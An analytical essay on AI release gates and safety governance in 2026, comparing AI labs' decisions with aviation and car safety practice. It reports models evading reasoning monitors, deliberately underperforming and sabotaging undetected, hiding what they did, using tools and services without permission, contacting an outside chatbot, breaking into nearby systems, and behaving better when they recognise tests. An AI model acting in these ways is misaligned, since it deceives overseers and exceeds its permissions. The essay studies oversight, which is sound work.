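| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into nearby systems when its assigned task is very hard or impossible | 56% of tests | Never |
| Serious misbehavior flagged in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by staff | Baseline | About half as much |

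If each disguised request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and separate filters or the staff who investigate suspicious accounts may still catch a request that gets past the model's training. OpenAI therefore needs those other safeguards to work well.

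The second result is encouraging but has the same limit as Uber's mileage. If OpenAI ran 100 of these tests (a hypothetical number) and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Astra may also behave differently outside tests built to resemble a known incident.

On release day OpenAI disclosed a contrary result about its main backup against a misbehaving model, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious actions. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

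OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that the evasion had appeared mostly when testers asked for it and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break the rules. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are accurate, but the monitor is a backup in case they aren't, and Astra had weakened it. Unlike Cruise in the weeks after its crash, OpenAI at least gave outsiders the evidence they needed to raise this objection.

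OpenAI limited some of the risk by giving Astra's strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such interruptions would annoy paying customers, so the company accepted a commercial cost. But the staged rollout was short. The first organizations got access on September 3, and ordinary subscribers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough time to notice frequent faults, but not a rare or carefully hidden attack.

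For this release, a preset threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of the work, add safeguards and restrict access. No preset number determined when the safeguards were good enough, so OpenAI had to use its judgment. The two September announcements don't name the person who approved the release or include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they don't mention competitors. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic throughout, and its publicity for the launch was unrestrained. Competition or publicity could have shortened the four weeks, but the announcements contain no evidence that either did.

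### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that day that the company had abandoned a planned October launch. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

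Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive, trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. She said it also went beyond its instructions, for example by using outside tools and services without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). These problems make each other worse. If a model deletes the wrong files and reports it, the user can restore them from backups, but if it reports that everything went well, the user may not find out until the backups are gone.

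Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how companies make them.

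Jain's use of the word "bar" suggests that OpenAI compared the model with an existing standard. The decision is also consistent with the company's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to let deception block a launch. But OpenAI has not published the threshold that GPT-6.1 failed to reach or the two models' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 missed a fixed criterion or senior staff judged the results too bad.

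OpenAI may have had other motives for the cancellation. One of its models in training had contacted an outside chatbot only eight days earlier, and another incident of a model exceeding its permissions would have been very embarrassing. The White House was also about to announce its safety accord with AI companies. But a company acting mainly for publicity would probably have announced the decision itself instead of confirming it after a newspaper report. The cancellation also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it could have presented the model.

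The day after the cancellation, OpenAI made a different kind of release decision, which got less attention. It added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) about "dots", always-on personal agents that run on the model and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. The model had passed its review at the start of the month, but the new product gave it more opportunities to exceed its instructions. In early December OpenAI extended the agents from its more expensive plans to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported. A company that reviews only new models could miss the added risk of giving an old one more access. OpenAI documented the agents, but the appendix alone doesn't show who approved them or on what evidence.

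OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it had shelved GPT-6.1. Barez's comments in September raise the main question about any such successor, which is whether it has really improved or has only been trained to do well on the tests that exposed its predecessor's problems. In the second case, the problems may still appear elsewhere. Good results on new tests that the developers had not used during training would be better evidence of a real improvement.

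### What employees feared in November

On November 24, 2026, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

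OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

The article is weaker evidence than a test result. It gives no figure for "many", the employees were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The replies are consistent with the employees' account but don't confirm the details. Still, the employees had seen models that no outsider could examine, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 had already shown that at least one new model had failed in ways similar to those they described.

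Employees may also hesitate to speak, which would make the public record look better than the truth. OpenAI used to require departing staff to choose between criticizing the company and keeping their vested shares, a practice it abandoned in 2024 after journalists exposed it. In October 2026 it defended firing several safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and there is too little public evidence to judge these cases. But engineers who see a dismissal and don't know the reasons for it may keep quiet, even if it was justified.

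### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Research on a smaller scale would continue.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better.
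- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Anthropic's delay was unusual because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. Boeing, Uber and Cruise stopped after someone had died or been seriously injured, and OpenAI's pauses that summer followed a break-in and a worrying test result. Anthropic's delay also came at the earliest release gate, before the model existed, when a company loses the least by stopping and nobody has a finished product to defend.

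The written rules did not require the pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and nine months later it paused on its own. It could have ended the pause the next day without breaking any rule. Outsiders can check whether six weeks have passed, but the condition for new releases, better filters, leaves much more to the company's judgment.

Anthropic had reasons to want good publicity. Starting on November 18, more than a thousand people signed a statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called the company "not a safe AI company". Anthropic went public on November 19, and the Axios article appeared the following week. Amodei was also asking Congress for laws that would bind competitors, and a voluntary delay made that request more credible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". None of this proves that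 the delay was for show, since a company that sincerely wanted slower development would act in much the same way.

Anthropic's lead over its competitors probably made the pause on releases easier to accept. Claude Fable 5.2, which it had introduced earlier in November, was already on sale, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of every other model, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay in training was a greater disadvantage, because competitors could use the time to catch up.

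The six-week delay would probably have little effect on the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate doesn't cover Amodei's stated purpose, which was to make Anthropic's own next model safer. Six weeks could be enough to fix known security weaknesses, but is much less likely to be enough to solve the problems that Anthropic's employees described to Axios. Even if those problems remained unsolved, the company would have to decide in January whether to start training.

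## Which older practices can work for AI release gates

In January, Anthropic's executives will decide, largely on their own judgment, whether to start training the company's next model. Older industries have developed practices that give such judgments a firmer basis. By December 2026, AI companies had tried at least parts of six of these practices, mostly for only a few months.

### How AI differs from aircraft and cars

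An aircraft failure rated as catastrophic may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. AI developers haven't agreed on acceptable failure rates, or on whether to count failures per task, per user or per day. Even for cars, a fully numerical total of the risks from different sources is "not currently achievable", according to Favarò and colleagues.

A frontier model's uses are also open-ended. A safety case covers deployment only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Waymo can specify the streets, speeds and weather its cars will drive in. An AI developer can't list everything customers will ask a model to do, and customers also connect the model to their own software. OpenAI notes that this surrounding setup, which it calls the "harness", can change how a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. A good test result may therefore not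 hold once a customer gives the model new tools.

Unlike a car in a brake test, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint research with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior.

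Another difference is that an AI model, unlike a half-built airliner, can cause damage while it is still a research project, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Competition also works differently in AI. Boeing and Airbus were rivals, but a new aircraft from either company could not carry passengers until a regulator had certified it. An AI company that holds back a model has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

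### Criteria fixed before testing

An AI company using this practice would write down, before testing a model, which results would permit release and which would block it. For example, it might permit release only if the model exceeds its permissions in at most one of 1,000 realistic tasks. It would then give the dated document to someone outside the development team, such as a board committee, so that managers couldn't later choose a limit the model already met.

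OpenAI does part of this by setting test scores for capability thresholds in advance and requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this gate mandatory in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* but doesn't give the passing mark.

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, would limit the probability of harm, as aviation rules do. Suppose a company decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by at most one in 10,000. If 100 people a year seek the model's help with such an attack, the limit allows it to raise each person's chance of success by about one in a million. No laboratory study could measure a change that small. Companies therefore have to test for abilities, but stating a risk limit would still require them to explain why they set a capability threshold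 where they did.

Fixed criteria fail when a model misbehaves in a way nobody planned to test, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did. Companies must therefore be able to revise their criteria, but that also lets them weaken any that would block a release. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

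A company could reduce both problems by making criteria easier to tighten than to relax. Any reviewer could add a blocking concern at any time, but once testing had begun, only people outside the product team could relax a criterion, and they would have to publish their reasons. The FDA has a similar role under a predetermined change control plan, because the manufacturer can't lower the agreed passing score on its own.

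### An approver outside the product team

Boeing had no independent approver for the stronger version of MCAS. At an AI company, an independent approver could block a release and speak to the board without going through the chief executive. Their pay and promotion wouldn't depend on launching models.

Internal audit would add a second check. An internal audit department examines whether managers follow the company's risk procedures, and it reports to the board instead of to those managers. Its staff could review a few recent releases without having to predict what a model can do. They would check whether the testers ran every planned test, whether the approvers saw the bad results, and whether anyone's objection was dropped before it reached senior managers or the board. Much of what went wrong between Boeing's engineers and its directors was this kind of procedural failure.

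OpenAI moved in this direction with its September 2026 guidelines for frontier training. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

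These vetoes are stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's role in public releases, where it can only advise. But they apply to training runs, and only OpenAI executives hold them. OpenAI must also give oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the safety cases, although this doesn't ensure that a director reads them.

A veto is worth little if its holder is afraid to use it. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October raised concerns about this fear with the committee and two other oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to raise concerns "an essential safety mechanism", though they have an obvious interest in the dispute.

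The board could protect the head of safety and the chief auditor, the most important objectors, by deciding their appointment, pay and dismissal itself. A chief executive who wanted to remove either of them would first have to convince the directors. Junior staff would need another route, such as the ombudsman that Boeing agreed to appoint in its settlement.

### Safety cases for training and release

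A safety case begins with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that two more weeks of training won't cause serious harm outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, its isolated environment would contain an attempt, and monitors would detect an escape in time for staff to stop it.

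OpenAI's guidelines follow roughly this structure. Staff must review the training data and the programs that score the model's work, so that the model doesn't learn to cheat for a high score. They must also track whether the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. Security teams repeatedly attack the isolated environment to find weaknesses. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use, and investigators can consult them after an incident.

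Breaking the argument into parts also shows where it could fail. Suppose each of the three protections fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one run in a million. But a model skilled enough to break out of its environment may also be skilled at hiding from the monitors. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, all three protections fail together in one run in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A second sensor on the 737 MAX would likewise have given less protection against faults that affected both sensors.

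OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which predates the guidelines, argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and noted that safety cases could inform decisions about internal use.

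The most serious criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgment without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies could then cite that approval. Westover also thinks the method acts too late, because it slows development only when danger is imminent, and that it wouldn't prevent thieves from using a company's stolen research to build dangerous models.

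AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 supports the worry about false reassurance.

Even a weak written argument is easier to challenge than an executive's unexplained confidence. Anyone who read AECL's analysis could have seen that it left out programming errors, and a dissent report is meant to catch such gaps. Narrow claims are also easier to support than broad ones. If a company can make a convincing case for two more weeks of isolated training but not for unrestricted public use, it should approve only the training.

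A safety case should also expire when one of its claims turns out to be false. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs, for example if someone finds a new security flaw. These practices don't remove the pressure Westover describes. They help only if the company treats an unconvincing case as a reason to stop, and outsiders need to read the cases to check whether it does.

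### Staged rollout and the 10,000-task example

A staged rollout of a model can begin with a small group of internal testers (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic controlled who could use their strongest hacking models by limiting them to selected organizations. A cap like Waymo's would also control how much people use them.

Suppose an AI company tests a model on 10,000 tasks that represent real use and sees no serious failures. By the rule of three, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below three in 10,000. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, that limit allows about 3,000 serious failures daily. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

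| Representative tasks without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Now suppose the company caps use at 100,000 tasks a day. The same failure rate would cause at most about 30 failures a day instead of 3,000. If the rate really were that high, staff could discover the problem on the first day and withdraw the model after dozens of failures. If a month passed without a failure, the company would have evidence from three million real tasks, and the upper limit at full scale would drop to ten failures a day.

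This works only if the company notices the failures. If its monitoring catches half of them, a month with no detected failures supports a limit of 20 a day instead of 10. Users may not report failures they can't see, such as when a model's output falsely states that the work is finished.

The cap doesn't change the chance that any one task goes wrong or the damage a single failure can do. Cutting failures from 3,000 a day to 30 helps a lot if the model sometimes deletes the wrong file, but if it might help someone build a biological weapon, the first failure could be catastrophic and could happen on the first day. A company with that kind of risk has to limit what the model can do and who can use it, and it needs good evidence that its safeguards work before anyone gets access.

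The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use. If the model recognized 9,000 of the 10,000 tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 would be evidence of its ordinary behavior, and they would support an upper limit of 30,000 failures a day. Attackers create a similar problem because they keep trying unusual requests until one works.

OpenAI has found that tests are more useful when they reproduce the settings and long working sessions of real use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. One of its models retained instructions less reliably in long sessions, a fault that short tests could easily miss. The company changed the model's training and added controls. It then replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the controls caught far more of the bad actions. This is only modest evidence, as with Uber's simulation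 of the Tempe crash, because the failures were already known.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company, with access to unreleased models and internal records, but belong to an outside organization. This reverses the FAA's delegated approval at Boeing, where the company's own employees acted on the regulator's behalf.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give such assessors access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations:

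| Organization | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | A model's internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
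| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for confidential information to be redacted, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can bring disputes to it.

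Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees it hasn't already approved.

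The assessors do not see internal communications such as Slack messages, which Quinn Emanuel's lawyers relied on to reconstruct Cruise's decisions. An assessor who sees only test results and official documents can judge the tests but cannot tell whether managers ignored a warning.

Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations with staff. It needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or its own independent evidence, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and the choice of organizations but concludes that the program doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also questions Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's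 announcement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because it would cover research models like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce's published terms also don't let it delay a release, so assessors in this position can only inform the decision.

Even so, the pilot gives OpenAI's directors a detailed account of safety from people who don't report to the chief executive, which Boeing's directors lacked. The committee can halt a release if the assessors find something serious. Outside assessments have also produced results that a company might have preferred not to publicize. NPR notes that a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research worried people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

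A law could prevent companies from choosing all the terms themselves. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills that the legislature had passed and sent to the governor. One would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and the other would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among the five elements he wants in federal legislation and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Assessors who depend on a company's goodwill for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, and a legal right of access would weaken that incentive.

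### Stop rules and waiting periods

A stop rule works best when the system stops by default and people have to decide to restart it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by the deadline. It therefore pauses even if staff do nothing because they are asleep, busy or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

The incident of September 20, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, shows a gap in that rule. Somebody began checking within minutes, so a pause that depends on an unanswered alert might never have started. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since described a stricter rule for training, under which work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The stricter rule fits the incident much better because it depends on what the model has done, not on how quickly staff respond.

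A company can pause one training run without stopping all its research, and it has less reason to cut the pause short if it can keep learning in the meantime. While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August, the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behavior, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

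A waiting period applies to every new model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The wait is meant to prevent each model from building its successor faster than people can check the result. During the wait, the company could test the model and watch how it behaves in other work.

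Anthropic's own 14-day trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants for everyone. If staff gave a model 100,000 closely monitored tasks a day, 14 days without a serious failure would put an upper bound of about two in a million on the serious failure rate, and 90 days would lower it to about one in three million. Neither period would reveal a fault that appears only once the model has been given more power or a better opportunity.

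Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these waits would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by upgrading its research model in many small steps. Regulators could close that gap by measuring each model against the last one that completed a full wait. Lifland supports the idea but recommends a longer period.

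Companies may also set the length to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up. Amodei's answer is legislation that would bind every frontier developer and let the government block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and Boeing's defense of the MAX shows why that condition matters.

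Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models the government should block, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather give the government that power than let companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

Foreign competitors are harder to bind. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers would have weaker American models whose answers they could train on, and less advanced research to steal. This argument is strongest while Chinese companies are behind and depend on American progress. It would be much weaker if they caught up, which a long delay would help them do. Unless China agrees to slow down too, the argument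 therefore supports a delay of two or three months better than one of several years.

How much an American company loses by waiting depends on whether the others wait too. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the limit should be or how a company would pass.

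A company can probably also afford to take small steps alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its training delay and 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too short to matter. A 90-day wait while a competitor sold a stronger model would be a much harder test.
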